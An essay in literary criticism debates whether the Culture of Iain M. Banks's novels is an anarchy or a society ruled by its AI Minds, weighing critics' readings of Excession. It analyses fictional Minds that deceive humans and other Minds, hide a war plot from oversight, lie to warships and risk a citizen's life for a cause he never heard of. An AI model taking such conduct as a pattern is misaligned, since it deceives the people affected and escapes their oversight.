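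But speed explains only part of the humans' ignorance, because preparing the plot took much longer than the fighting. Dajeil Gelian lived for forty years inside the ship that was building the war fleet, apparently without noticing. She had no reason to look, and most Minds did not know about the fleet either. The novel shows that no human found out about the plot, but it does not show that no human could have. Critics can fairly say that the suspicious Minds could act on their suspicions. They could share what they knew in private and ask well-armed friends for help, and when the *Killing Time* learned of the theft, it could chase the stolen ships itself. A human who somehow learned the truth would have had to take it to a Mind and hope that Mind was not part of the plot.

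Pattie's remark is about how Banks built the story, and minor characters are not necessarily subjects of a dictator. A thriller about a submarine crew may never mention the voters who elected the government that sent the crew to sea. Fetlińska deliberately leaves the politics aside and asks why such powerful machines look after humans at all. Her answer is that the Minds have feelings much like ours, which lead them to sympathise with biological life. She names Robert Duggan (2012) among the critics who did take up the politics, and says he considers *Excession* a cornerstone in the development of the Culture because it examines space in a political context.

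So the humans' small role supports the third step only because it results from the crisis moving too fast for them and the Minds withholding information from them. One human, Byr Genar-Hofoen, does affect events, because the *Sleeper Service* would not go to the Excession unless he came aboard. But he doesn't know how much depends on him, and his presence matters only because a ship has taken an interest in his private life.

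### Kindness, and what happened to the keeper

The *Sleeper Service*'s treatment of Genar-Hofoen and Dajeil is a small example of benevolent power. The ship thinks the former lovers should talk, so it uses a galactic emergency to bring them together. It means well, and things seem to work out for both of them. Dajeil decides to have her child and stays with the ship, and Genar-Hofoen gets a new body as a member of the Affront, whose company he has always preferred. The critics' point is that the ship made the decision, which would be just as true if things had gone badly.

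Jacobs makes the strongest claim for the Minds' kindness, writing that Banks has nothing like HAL 9000, the computer that murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that "no Mind ever harms a person". The death of Gestra Ishmethit, the keeper of the ship store at Pittance, is a good test of this claim, because a Mind led the Affront to him and they killed him.

One could say in Jacobs's defence that the *Attitude Adjuster* did not do the killing and that it saved a copy of Ishmethit's mind. One could add that Banks defines murder in the Culture as *irretrievable* brain-death. Ishmethit got a new body and went back to his model ships, so by that definition nobody murdered him. According to The Culture Wiki, he later travelled with the *Sleeper Service* to another galaxy.

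This defence is not very comfortable. The copy was aboard the *Attitude Adjuster* when the *Killing Time* attacked, and Ishmethit survived because the *Killing Time* took the copy before the *Attitude Adjuster* destroyed itself. Otherwise, his death would presumably have been murder even in the Culture's sense. The Affront also killed him before anyone restored him, and most people would call that harm. If someone lets armed robbers into a house and they kill a man asleep there, the person who let them in is still to blame even if a hospital later brings him back to life.

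Ishmethit was a Culture citizen living quietly on Culture property, so his case cannot be defended by saying that the Minds are kind to their own people and ruthless only towards outsiders. Jacobs makes roughly that distinction when he turns to Special Circumstances, noting that not everyone in the galaxy belongs to the Culture.

The claim is even weaker if machines count as people, as Banks says they do. The *Killing Time* destroys several of the stolen warships while hunting the *Attitude Adjuster*, and most of those ships had Minds, which knew nothing of the plot. Jacobs was probably thinking only of humans.

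The keeper's death shows that the Minds can decide to risk a citizen's life for a cause he has never heard of, though none of this makes them cruel in general. The fifth step would hold even if Jacobs were right.

### Passengers, pets and parasites

One of the critics' best lines comes from Banks himself, who writes in his essay that humans and independent drones on starships have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The line is partly a joke, and it applies to ships, whereas most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals. But Banks also says that the nature of a ship limits what its people can usefully vote on. They can ask for more parkland or a detour to watch a supernova, but the ship decides, although he says even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen".

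In a September 2025 blog essay, *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, Boris the Brave extends the comparison to the whole Culture. He enjoys "oppositional reading", his term for deliberately interpreting a novel against its obvious meaning. He argues that most of the books take the viewpoint of Culture members who accept their society's ideology, so he believes their general claims only when events confirm them. He also rejects explanations based on the needs of the story. He concludes that the Minds treat humans more like pets than independent agents, spoiling them with treats while keeping them away from any real influence.

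Boris the Brave's main evidence is that the Culture's humans are too alike. The Culture has thousands of times as many people as present-day Earth, from several species, yet they share nearly all the same values. Even Gurgeh, who seems unusual, is only rather competitive and bored. No cult becomes a threat, and nobody raises an army of clones, although the technology would allow it. He thinks someone must be controlling the population, either by very subtle propaganda or, more probably, by altering its genes.

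This argument is ingenious, but it depends heavily on what Banks left out. The novels mostly follow Contact because, as Jacobs says, that is where the conflict is, so they are a poor sample of ordinary life. Boris the Brave also says that the Culture apparently has no sociopaths and has to recruit an outsider when it needs one, but Banks says in his essay that the Culture does have megalomaniacs, whom it mostly diverts into elaborate games, and that Contact employs a few of its antisocial citizens. He confirms that nearly everyone carries altered genes, but the changes he lists are for health, pleasure and somewhat higher intelligence, not political opinions.

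Boris the Brave makes surprisingly little use of *Excession*. He cites it mainly for the point that a Mind occasionally drifts so far from the Culture's values that it goes rogue, and the others destroy it. From this he infers that the established Minds keep power through force and monitoring, and that they have locked in the values of the Minds present at the Culture's founding. He never mentions the trap for the Affront, which supports one of his claims and makes another harder to believe. He says that Minds cannot or will not inspect each other before one of them does something malicious, and the plotters do get a long way before anyone catches them. But this also means that the monitoring meant to keep the Minds in line can't be very good.

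He originally had another example from *Excession*, involving a ship called the *Absconding with Style*. A reader commented under the essay that they could not find any reference to the ship. He replied that an AI had made it up while he was refreshing his memory of the plot, and that he had deleted the line. He thought he remembered a ship with a secret supply of exotic matter, but did not want to go through the book to check. He may have been half remembering the *Sleeper Service*, whose secret fleet would have been a better example. The mistake does not undermine the rest of his argument, but it is a reason to check anything he says about the novel.

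Another commenter disagreed with him about uniformity, writing that Banks never meant the Culture as a perfect utopia and that many Special Circumstances agents lose heart. The commenter's best example was from *Look to Windward*, in which two groups on an Orbital argue for centuries over a huge cable-car system. This suggests that people with everything they need can still disagree, though the commenter allowed that such disputes might seem less important to the long-lived Minds.

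The cable cars are good evidence against a drugged and docile population. They are weaker evidence against rule by the Minds, because a benevolent ruler could leave a transport scheme to the residents. A third commenter doubted that the essay was even contrarian, because *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel, is told mostly from the viewpoint of the Culture's enemy, so readers start out inclined to see the Culture as the villain. This commenter, who had read the series only as far as *Excession*, and some years earlier, added that "the Minds are the aliens".

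### Special Circumstances as the exception to the rules

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, ask why right-wing technology billionaires admire novels by a socialist. Elon Musk, for example, has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and the company that manages his family's money is called Excession. Boucher and McAvan answer that the novels describe a comfortable future under benevolent machines, and that Special Circumstances seems to excuse whatever one has to do to reach it.

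Boucher and McAvan describe Special Circumstances as a "state of exception", a term associated with the German jurist Carl Schmitt. Schmitt held that the sovereign is whoever decides when an emergency justifies setting the ordinary rules aside. The Culture tolerates nearly everything at home, but Special Circumstances breaks its rules abroad, supposedly to protect the Culture's values. Boucher and McAvan quote *Consider Phlebas*, where Banks calls it "the elite of the elite, in a society which abhorred elitism". They think this makes authoritarian politics look legitimate. They read the novels as ironic and ambivalent, and they blame the billionaires for missing the irony rather than accusing Banks of wanting that effect.

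Their article gives *Excession* one paragraph. The Minds split into two camps, one curious about the Excession and the other eager to use it to trap the Affront. In the end the Excession judges the Culture unready, much as the Culture judges less advanced societies, but unlike the Culture, it leaves the inferior civilisation alone. They say a reader who misses the irony sees only a hierarchy in which higher civilisations may manipulate lower ones for good ends. This is a clever reading of the epilogue, but their account of the trap is less reliable. They say the plotters wanted to defeat the Affront without fighting them, when the whole purpose of the scheme was to bring about a war.

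Critics can still use Schmitt's idea to identify a ruler by who decides what happens in an emergency, rather than by who votes in referenda on parkland. In *Excession*, a self-appointed group of Minds makes the emergency decisions.

Schmitt's idea of the sovereign does not fit the plotters perfectly. His sovereign can suspend the rules and have people accept it, but the plotters claim no such right. They fake a case of self-defence so that the rest of the Culture will go to war under its ordinary rules. That looks more like fraud than sovereignty, although a successful fraud would have started the same war. The plotters also fail to meet the standard Banks had in mind for interference. He told Roberts that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove, and not simply assert, that its interference was generally right. The plotters offered no proof to the society they were taking to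 war.

### Horza's charge

Bora Horza Gobuchul, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, makes the charge bluntly. He is a mercenary working for the Idirans, religious fanatics at war with the Culture. When a Culture agent asks why he chose the Idirans' side, he answers, "You're ruled by your machines," and calls the Culture an evolutionary dead end. He knows that the Idirans kill people in great numbers, but says they are at least "on the side of life". Boucher and McAvan, who quote the exchange, describe him as a defector from the Culture, but he was never one of its citizens.

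Horza makes his accusation about five centuries before the Affront war, so he cannot be responding to the plot. He says the Culture has handed its affairs to the Minds and its people have gone soft. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Political History of the Future* (2018) treats this as the first statement of a complaint that other characters repeat throughout the series. The Culture's victory in the Idiran War, which killed billions, complicates the claim that its people are soft.

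The same essay disagrees with the critic Paul Kincaid, whose book on Banks reads the series as one long condemnation of the Culture. Lawyers, Guns & Money calls the Culture's good works neurotic and self-flattering, but argues that Banks was always on the Culture's side in the end. Yet it takes for granted that this extremely free society "is governed by AIs". A reader can evidently agree with Horza about who is in charge and still prefer the Culture to anything he offers.

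Kara.Reviews' *Consider Phlebas* reads the novel's ending as a refutation of Horza. He loses everything he cares about in a failed attempt to capture a Mind, and none of it affects the outcome of the war. The Mind survives, joins the Culture's fleet and names itself after him. The reviewer concludes that Banks is justifying the Culture's reliance on machines. He may be, but the ending shows only that relying on them works. It doesn't refute Horza's claim that the machines rule the Culture, because a ruler could also win a war and honour a dead enemy.

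The Minds' plot in *Excession* is better evidence than Horza ever had that machines decide the largest questions. It gives much less support to his belief that the Culture is a dead end, or to his choice of allies. Those allies, the Idirans, were fighting to impose their religion on other people, so Horza must have objected to the Culture's rulers being machines rather than to its having rulers at all.

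## The case that the Culture is still an anarchy

The defence starts with voting, which Horza leaves out. Banks says in his 1994 essay that the Culture's politics consists of referenda. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. There is no parliament to screen proposals or president to veto results.

### Ballots and short levers

Both humans and machines can vote. If an issue concerns only part of a habitat, everyone who can reasonably claim that the outcome would affect them may vote on it. The Mind that runs an Orbital has one vote, as does each of its residents, of whom there may be fifty billion, so the Mind should lose if it wants something that most residents don't.

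Most of the politics happens before the vote, when people set out their positions on the information network, and Banks thinks this is when an individual can have the most influence. The humans who take turns as liaison officers afterwards gain little power from the job. This is deliberate, because one of the few rules the Culture keeps strictly is that people's access to power should be in inverse proportion to their desire for it. Anyone hoping for a political career finds that the levers of power are "extremely widely distributed, and very short", so many people each have only a little influence.

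*The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, quotes Gurgeh, the game player in *The Player of Games*, complaining to a drone that the individual is obsolete and that no one person can have a real effect any more. Norman responds that people in the Culture are free to do almost anything except commit murder. That doesn't quite answer the complaint, which is about influence rather than freedom. A defender of the Culture could accept Gurgeh's point, because a society in which one person can have a great effect is also one in which one person can do great harm. But General Systems Vehicles have much more influence than humans or ordinary drones, and Gurgeh's complaint is hard to apply to one like the *Sleeper Service*, which helps to end a war.

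In *Look to Windward*, the residents of Masaq' Orbital argue over a cable-car system and its pylons. Norman describes how they first held a vote in the area where the pylons stood and, when that didn't settle the matter, eventually opened the vote to anyone on the Orbital. This exposes a problem with letting everyone affected vote, since whoever decides who is affected may well decide the result. Even so, the residents kept trying to settle the dispute by voting.

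Banks also discusses the rare case of a parent who maltreats a child. People close to them may supervise the child's upbringing, usually with help from a Mind or other machine and after a small democratic process of their own. The parent presumably has little choice, but an anarchy can restrain people as long as nobody holds an office that entitles them to do it. The slap-drone that follows a murderer is harder to defend on these grounds, because Banks doesn't explain who assigns it.

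Equal votes also don't give everyone an equal say. If influence comes from arguing on the network, a Mind that can talk with millions of people at once has an enormous advantage over a human who can talk with a few. Even if it argued honestly, it could get its way most of the time. A Mind or some lesser machine also carries out the result, so the voters depend on machines both during the debate and after the vote.

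Ships are an exception, as Banks concedes when he remarks that even the most arrogant at least "pretend to listen". He calls the people aboard guests of the ship, which is probably the right word, because they aren't its subjects, but they don't own it and can't outvote it on where it goes. The exception could cover three trillion people, since Banks estimates that as many as one citizen in ten may be travelling between the stars at a given moment.

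### The argument from life in space

In the essay, Banks also gives a reason for expecting anarchy that does not depend on voting. He argues that power on a planet rests on territory. Tribes and nations live on a surface, so a strong government can surround a rebellious town, cut off its supplies and wait. A ship or habitat in space has to supply nearly all its own needs to keep its people alive, so a government has little to withhold from it. If the ship or habitat can move, it can also leave.

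That leaves the government with force. A ship in a vacuum is easy to destroy, but destroying it also destroys whatever the government hoped to gain by controlling it. The government might still do it as a warning to others, but Banks thinks this usually backfires. If a government finds a hundred rebels in a large population and kills them all, he says, it has two or three hundred by the end of the day. He concedes that the government will sometimes win anyway, and he assumes that this had happened in the Culture's past. But the rebels will try again, and they need to win only once.

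The other half of the argument is that people aboard a spaceship know they depend on each other and on the machines that keep them alive, so over several generations they come to share property and work closely together. Their dealings with other ships can stay casual. Banks sums this up as "socialism within, anarchy without", and claims that it will happen in the long run, whatever kind of society the settlers came from.

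In *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels*, Kross (2017) finds the optimism "almost breathtaking". She notes that in stories about isolated groups, such as *Lord of the Flies*, people usually form hierarchies and turn on each other. She admires Banks for imagining something better, but she has also found a weak step in his argument. A shared need for air could produce equality, or it could produce a captain whom nobody dares to contradict, as the dangers of the sea often did on sailing ships.

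A larger gap is that the argument shows how ships could free themselves from states, but not how people could free themselves from ships. Banks begins with crews and inhabitants breaking away from governments. By the time of the novels, the ship is a Mind, and everything that once protected the crew now protects the Mind. The *Sleeper Service* is a near-perfect example. It can make whatever it needs and outrun anyone who follows it, and for forty years no government could have inspected what it was building, even if one had existed.

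The argument also fits Orbitals badly, although most of the Culture's people live on them. Unlike a ship, an Orbital can't escape a siege. It is probably protected by having nothing worth taking. According to Banks, the loose debris in an ordinary solar system almost always contains enough material for at least one full Orbital, so an invader who wanted one could build it more easily than steal it.

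"Anarchy without" also covers less than it seems to. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of a government above countries, which can be democracies or tyrannies at home. If Banks means the same thing about ships, his slogan describes relations between the Minds, while the critics are asking about the people who live on board. "Socialism within" is mainly about who gets the goods and only partly about who decides. So a defender needs both parts of the essay. The ballots have to keep a habitat's Mind from ruling its residents, and life in space has to keep any group of Minds from ruling the rest.

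### No capital to capture

Damnjanović (2023) argues in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* that the Culture is not a state in any meaningful sense, because it has no fixed territory, formal government or apparatus of coercion. She looks for six features of the communist society that Marx and Engels imagined and finds five, including the disappearance of the state. The missing feature is that people would live mainly with and for others, and she thinks the Culture is much too individualistic for that.

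Damnjanović finds that one of the state's jobs remains, coordination, and that the artificial intelligences do it. The difference between coordinating and governing matters a great deal to the defence. A coordinator can tell a visiting ship which dock is free but can't punish it for using another, as a government could. Damnjanović blurs this distinction early in the article, where she describes the Culture as "mostly governed by Minds".

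Norman quotes *Surface Detail*, a later Culture novel, which describes a civilisation deliberately spread across the galaxy with "no centre, no nexus, no home planet". Any one General Systems Vehicle could rebuild the Culture from nothing. This dispersal is partly a precaution against disaster, but it would also make a coup difficult, because there is no capital to occupy and no leader to arrest. A general in *Look to Windward* is appalled to hear that the Culture has no uniforms, and concludes that dissidents must be running it. Human Iterations' *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism* (2008), an anarchist's essay on the series, calls the Culture more of a tendency than a formal body.

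People can also leave. The minority that opposed the Idiran War declared itself neutral and split off, and the Zetetic Elench, which loses a ship near the Excession, began as another breakaway group. Few real states would let a province secede because it opposed a war. However, leaving is easier with a ship, which means finding a Mind that also wants to go.

The best evidence that nobody commands the Culture is that its warships can refuse orders. In *The Player of Games*, an official of the Empire of Azad asks Gurgeh whether he could buy a fleet of warships to keep other people off a planet he had claimed. Gurgeh explains that the Culture's ships are sentient, so the official could try telling one what to do but wouldn't get very far. Damnjanović quotes the exchange to show that private property makes no sense in the Culture, but it is at least as relevant to power, because dictators need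 soldiers who obey and the Culture makes its warships intelligent enough to argue.

This explains why the *Attitude Adjuster* could not simply order the warships at Pittance to attack and had to lie to them. It also shows how far the *Sleeper Service* departed from normal practice when it built eighty thousand warships without Minds. That fleet could not object to orders, so the Culture was fortunate that the *Sleeper Service* controlled it.

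### What the plotters could not order

A defender can argue that if the plotters ruled the Culture, they would not have needed to conspire, since they use deceit or persuasion wherever a ruler would have given an order. They need the *Sleeper Service*, so the Gang asks it to come, and it sets a condition. They need the rest of the Culture to fight, so they arrange for the Affront to attack it. When the *Sleeper Service* learns what they are doing, it refuses to help, and they cannot make it obey.

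This is a good argument, but it proves less than it seems to. Governments with full legal power to declare war have also invented excuses for one, because they needed somebody's support, perhaps a parliament's or an ally's, and doubted they would get it honestly. The plotters' secrecy likewise shows that they needed somebody's agreement, but not necessarily the humans'. Other Minds were the ones who could have stopped them, and the plotters may have been hiding mainly from those. However, ships and habitats had voted on the last great war, so the plotters also had reason to expect a call for a vote on this one.

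The Minds that oppose the plot don't need anyone's permission to do so. The *Serious Callers Only* and the *Shoot Them Later* investigate their colleagues on their own initiative, and no law makes their inquiries treason. The *Killing Time* does ask permission before it chases the stolen fleet, which seems more like the conduct of a navy than of an anarchy. But it may only be following protocol, since it cares more about military discipline than most Culture ships do.

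A passage that Damnjanović quotes from *Excession* shows how advice can work as an order among Minds, which officially have no orders. After the *Fate Amenable To Change*, a nearby Culture ship, makes its first observations of the Excession, other Minds advise it very forcefully to do nothing more. It could in theory ignore them, because "it was its own ship", but in practice it has to do as they say because they know better. The ship calls this collective responsibility, "also known as sharing the blame".

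Damnjanović compares this with a scene from *Use of Weapons* in which Diziet Sma, a Special Circumstances agent, says that she has her orders. Her companion reminds her that they have "agreed-on courses of action", and she dutifully repeats the phrase. Banks is plainly making fun of the Culture, and the correction suggests that it may be hiding something from itself.

Still, advice is not always a disguised order. A ship that prodded an unknown and possibly lethal object against everyone's advice would deserve some of the blame for what followed. If the *Fate Amenable To Change* ignored the advice, the other ships would presumably stop trusting it and tell it less. The Culture deals with rude people in the same way.

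This kind of influence is a problem because nobody has agreed on its limits. A constitution can specify what a general may not order, but no equivalent rule limits what the Interesting Times Gang may advise, and there is no procedure for appealing against its advice. The plotters in the Gang exploit the other ships' trust. A formal ruler might have been easier to resist, because everyone would have known who was giving the orders.

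### An army without a government

The plotters also act from within Contact, which Banks compares to the army of a peaceful country. Army officers in many countries have staged border incidents to drag their governments into war. This did not make the officers the government, and at most they were disobeying it. On this view, the plot is a mutiny by a few members of an unusual organisation, and it reveals very little about the thirty trillion people who had no part in it.

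But the comparison is awkward for someone who thinks the Culture has no government. Mutinous officers have superiors, who can disown the war and put them on trial. If Contact is the army of an anarchy, it is not obvious who its superiors are. The only candidate in Banks's essay is the whole population, voting. His rule that anyone may call a vote on anything seems to cover Contact's actions, so in principle a citizen could propose that Contact leave the Affront alone.

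A citizen can call a ballot on any issue, but would first have to know about the plan, and the Culture's respect for privacy makes that harder. According to a passage Norman quotes from *The Player of Games*, the Culture has complete freedom of information in theory, but consciousness is private. Whatever a Mind holds in its own memory counts as part of its consciousness, as sacred as the contents of a human brain. An anarchist should approve of this, since a society that could search anyone's thoughts would be terrifying, but it also makes a Mind's memory an ideal place to hide a conspiracy.

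Special Circumstances also keeps large secrets, not only rogue Minds. According to Norman, it hides the existence of the Empire of Azad from most of the Culture's citizens in *The Player of Games*, then lets Gurgeh learn about it gradually to persuade him to go there. The empire is a whole civilisation with its own fleet, and the Culture is trying to overthrow it. Nobody in that book treats the secrecy as a mutiny. This weakens the claim that the plotters in *Excession* behaved quite unlike the rest of the organisation, although starting a war on the Culture itself goes much further.

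### Machines as administrators

Anarchists have traditionally expected people to run their own affairs, but in the Culture machines do most of this work. Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, describes a civilisation built on anarchist principles in which intelligent machines largely manage the community's affairs, freeing everyone else for more spiritual or enjoyable pursuits. He finds real similarities between anarchist thought and Banks's vision, but concludes that the novels raise problems that have "in a way outdistanced" the various schools of anarchism. He connects these problems to the computer systems that already regulate a growing number of social processes.

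People who worry that administrators will turn into rulers can take turns at the job or dismiss anyone who grows too fond of it, but in the Culture these older remedies would still leave humans dependent on Minds. The Culture does have a rota, but only for the human liaison officers. No human could take a turn as Hub, because no human could run the transport, the factories and several million conversations at once. Another Mind could replace the Hub, but the residents would be no closer to doing the work themselves. A person who follows an engineer's advice about a bridge isn't ruled by the engineer, but that person could in principle learn engineering, whereas no human in the Culture could learn enough to check a Mind's reasoning.

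A defender might reply that this is why the Culture works. Humans who crave power can't get it, because the jobs that carry it have gone to machines that want other things. Banks says that the Culture's artificial intelligences are designed to want to live, to experience and understand things, and to enjoy their own thoughts, but he doesn't list a desire to rule. So the humans live in an anarchy among themselves, and nobody above them wants to give orders.

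This argument is attractive, but it relies on the Minds' motives, and a wish to do good can have the same result as a wish for power. The plotters in *Excession* don't seem to want to govern anyone, but they are willing to put the entire Culture into a war to stop the Affront.

Brown (2012), in *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata*, shows how much a sympathetic reader may grant to the Minds. Brown, a professor of international relations at the London School of Economics, calls the Culture a "genuine utopia" overseen by enormously powerful and amazingly benign Minds. *Excession* is his favourite of the series, and he likes its Minds for their humour, their fits of pique and an un-human commitment to honesty. That honesty fits the Minds that uncover the plot, but others in the book deceive their allies, their enemies and each other. Brown concedes that some of the Minds have a degree of darkness.

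Brown's remarks on *The Hydrogen Sonata*, the last Culture novel, are more useful to the defence. In the novel, another civilisation's politicians try to suppress a secret about their past, and some Culture ships decide to get involved. Brown says that these ships effectively form a new Interesting Times Gang. This suggests that the Gang is less a hidden government than a group Minds form when a crisis interests them, much as neighbours might form a search party for a missing child. A critic could answer that only Minds ever take part.

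Other scholars prefer to call the Culture liberal, and *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth* (Binder, 2020), for example, treats it as a "liberal utopia". The description fits, but it doesn't help to show that the Culture is an anarchy, which depends on whether anybody has the authority to stop people from doing what they want. Liberalism is largely about what people are free to do, and a tolerant king could give his subjects most of the freedoms that the Culture's people enjoy.

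### How much Banks's word counts

Nearly all the evidence for the ballots comes from an essay rather than a story, so the defence depends on how far readers should believe Banks about his own invention. He opens the essay by joking that the Culture exists only in his mind and the minds of those who have read about it, which still gives readers some say in what the Culture is.

Banks has the most authority over plain facts that the novels leave out. If he says that the Culture has thirty trillion people, or that anyone may call a vote, readers should accept it unless a novel contradicts it. He has much less authority over how to interpret those facts. Whether voting makes his characters free is a political question, and readers can judge it as well as he could.

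Damnjanović remarks in a footnote that *Excession* somewhat undermines the idea that the Culture decides everything by referendum. That seems about right. The citizens' right to call a vote is no use to them in the novel's crisis, because the Minds withhold the important facts and events move too fast, though the novel doesn't show that they have lost it. The essay and the novel can both be true if the Culture is democratic about matters such as cable cars but much less so about how to deal with the Affront.

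Banks's interviews help the defence less than one might expect. When Roberts told him that many critics saw the Culture as an American libertarian ideal, Banks was astonished and asked which part of having no money or private property they had missed. He called the Culture "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and, at another point, described its politics as generally socialist or communitarian. These answers are about property and selfishness, so they would reassure someone who feared that the rich ran the Culture but do not address whether the Minds do.

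He also told Roberts that the Culture's technology is "absolutely at the command of the humans", but immediately added drones and Minds to those who command it, and explained that he meant technology that can't think or feel. He meant that people control their factories and terminals, not that they control the Minds, so the remark isn't a flat denial that machines rule.

In that interview, he defined a practical utopia as a society run for the general benefit of all rather than the particular benefit of a few. This definition also leaves room for a benevolent dictatorship, which could easily meet it if the dictator were good at the job, because it doesn't specify who runs the society. Even his joke about how closely he identified with the Culture, "La Culture: c'est moi", adapts a line usually credited to Louis XIV, an absolute monarch.

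Banks was willing to argue against himself in fiction, though this doesn't mean he secretly agreed with the critics. He told Roberts that in *Consider Phlebas* he had tried very hard to make the Culture look like the bad guys, at least at the start. He also said he would rather write the books and leave the analysis to others. Kross values the essay because Banks didn't have to give it an interesting plot, so his ideas come through almost undiluted. The lack of a plot also means that nobody in the essay has anything to gain by cheating. In *Excession*, Banks gave some of the Minds a cause they thought worth cheating for, and they pursued it without calling a vote.

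## Whether people who depend on the Minds are thereby ruled by them

The evidence that the Culture is an anarchy mostly concerns how Minds treat each other, while the evidence that it is a dictatorship mostly concerns humans. Each side may therefore be right about a different group. On this third view, the Minds live in an anarchy among themselves, while humans and ordinary drones depend on the Minds' goodwill.

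Depending on someone doesn't always mean being ruled by them. A diver's life depends on whoever works the air pump, but the pump operator doesn't rule the diver. If one person worked every diver's pump for life, though, and nobody else could learn how, the divers would be very careful about quarrelling with that person.

### An anarchist's objections

William Gillis, the anarchist who wrote the Human Iterations essay in 2008, likes much about the Culture. He agrees with Banks that hierarchy is hard to maintain in space, and that people who can make whatever they want have no use for private property. He also thinks anarchies are more efficient than other societies, in war as well as peace. He says he doesn't really care that the Culture "conspires to start wars and accidentally causes the occasional gigadeath", the conduct that worries most critics. He believes ends sometimes justify means,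 and he takes the Culture's word that it does more good than harm.

Gillis is bothered by how the Culture's people live together. He calls the division between Minds, drones and humans hierarchical because there is nothing in between. The Culture's people can alter themselves almost without limit, yet he finds no mention of a human or drone who kept improving until they became a Mind. With trillions of people and so much technology, he thinks many would have tried. Their absence looks even odder in *Excession*, where Ishmethit, the keeper at Pittance, once lived as a merman and Genar-Hofoen ends up as a member of the Affront, but none of the main human characters tries to become a Mind.

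He also finds the Culture's people strangely passive. They are proud of Special Circumstances, but hardly any of them set out to overthrow a tyrant themselves. Even the Zetetic Elench, who travel in search of experiences that will change them, live as passengers on ships, much as the Culture's people do. Worst of all, in his view, people rely on the Minds to make complicated things and don't try to become able to make them themselves.

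Gillis next objects that the whole order depends on the Minds' built-in liking for humans. Banks gives several reasons why the Minds don't change this part of themselves, but none fully satisfies him. He attributes their kindness to "gut-level conservatism and laziness" and complains that the Culture's ablest citizens "have yet to kill the cop in their heads". He seems to mean that Minds should treat humans well because they have worked out that it is right, not because somebody built them that way.

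The only character he finds anarchistic enough is the *Grey Area*, a ship that other Minds despise because it reads people's minds without their consent. It does so mainly to find fascists, whom it tortures and kills, and occasionally to help people get over a trauma or repair a relationship. Whatever its purpose, this intrusion makes the ship an odd model of freedom.

Gillis's last complaint is about secrecy, which he dislikes, and this is partly why he admires the *Grey Area*. The Culture's citizens pass the time with social games that depend on keeping information from each other. They set some limits on this secrecy but show no wish to reduce it, and their comfort with the resulting cruelty disturbs him.

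He doesn't connect this complaint with the plot, although the plot is the same habit on a much larger scale. The plot also undermines one of his compliments to the Culture, that crime becomes nearly impossible when anyone can record anything and send it to everyone else. The plotters got round this by committing their crime at a remote store where only a hermit lived.

Other anarchists are less critical. *Anarchist Science Fiction* (Mckay, 2013), written after Banks's death, recommends his novels, especially the Culture series, to all anarchists who enjoy science fiction. However, recommending the novels does not imply wanting to live in the society they describe.

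### People who are not the main characters

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about artificial intelligence, makes a related complaint in *Amputation of Destiny*. He thinks the Culture has the same problem with its Minds that *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* has with Aslan, a talking lion. Aslan defeats the witch, although four children are supposed to do it with his help. He had mustered the armies before the children arrived, and nothing in the plot explains why he needs them, so Yudkowsky says that "this story has an extra lion".

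He says his objection would stand even if the Culture forbade Minds to manipulate people. He asks whether readers wouldn't prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to "usurp the role of main character". He says anyone who answers that the Culture couldn't work without Minds has admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil. But people can need something without its being an evil. Few patients regard surgeons as an evil, even though they can't operate on themselves.

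Yudkowsky is more convincing about how people in the Culture spend their lives. When they want something, they ask a Mind how to get it, and the Mind provides it. They play very complicated games, but nothing lasting depends on who wins. They don't seem to get any cleverer over four centuries, whereas he thinks they ought to grow gradually into Minds.

He also attacks the idea that the Culture's good works justify its easy life. He argues that a good enough life needs no outside justification, and that if the Culture's life falls short, the Culture should change it. Good works can hardly give human lives their point when a Mind could do the same work better and faster. He says that "the humans need to be needed", but the Minds don't need them. His remedy is either to keep superintelligences away from people with human emotions or to create people whose emotions let them live happily alongside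 Minds that surpass them. This problem is one of his reasons for not building a conscious superintelligence.

Some of his readers were unconvinced. One commented that if humans can grow into Minds, somebody will do it first, and everyone else will again be less powerful than a Mind. Another argued that humans need the Minds to protect them from other humans who want power. That may be true of human history, but in *Excession* no human tries to take power, and the Minds themselves plan the war.

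*Excession* supports Yudkowsky's view of who the main characters are. The novel also puts the Minds, for once, in the humans' position, facing something that completely outclasses them. The Excession resists their probes, nearly destroys the *Sleeper Service* and judges their civilisation unready. Yet hardly anyone would say that it rules them, so one being can be far more powerful than others, and even threaten to destroy them, without ruling them. Political philosophers disagree about what else ruling requires.

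### A right to be obeyed

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. Power is only the ability to make people comply. A thief who takes Wolff's wallet at gunpoint has power over him but no authority, because Wolff has no duty to hand it over. When the government sends him a tax bill, it claims that he has a duty to pay, and he normally does pay, even when he thinks he could get away with not paying.

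To obey people, in this sense, is to do what they say because they say it. A listener who acts on a good reason they give is not obeying them. The book's first chapter, *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, illustrates this with a sinking ship. The captain gives orders about the lifeboats, and a passenger follows them because confusion would do more harm. The passenger isn't recognising the captain's authority, since he would follow another passenger's orders for the same reason if people were following those instead.

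The plotters are not rulers by Wolff's test, because they never claim that anyone owes them obedience. They aren't much like the thief either, because his victim knows that something is going on. They arrange matters so that the rest of the Culture will decide to fight for its own reasons, which would be good ones if the beliefs behind them were true.

A Mind that runs a habitat isn't a ruler by this test either, since it holds no office that entitles it to give orders. But Wolff also thinks people have a duty to judge for themselves what they ought to do, which poses more of a problem for the residents. They may take advice as long as they assess it, as a mathematician does by following another's proof. Someone learning from an explorer, however, has to take the explorer's word about places they can't see. On the largest questions, humans mostly have to take a Mind's word in the same way.

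Wolff accepts that trusting an expert is sometimes reasonable. He lets his doctor make medical decisions for him, but he doesn't make the doctor his legal adviser as well. A Hub's help covers far more of life than a doctor's, and people may live with it for centuries. They could give up much of their independence this way without anyone taking it from them.

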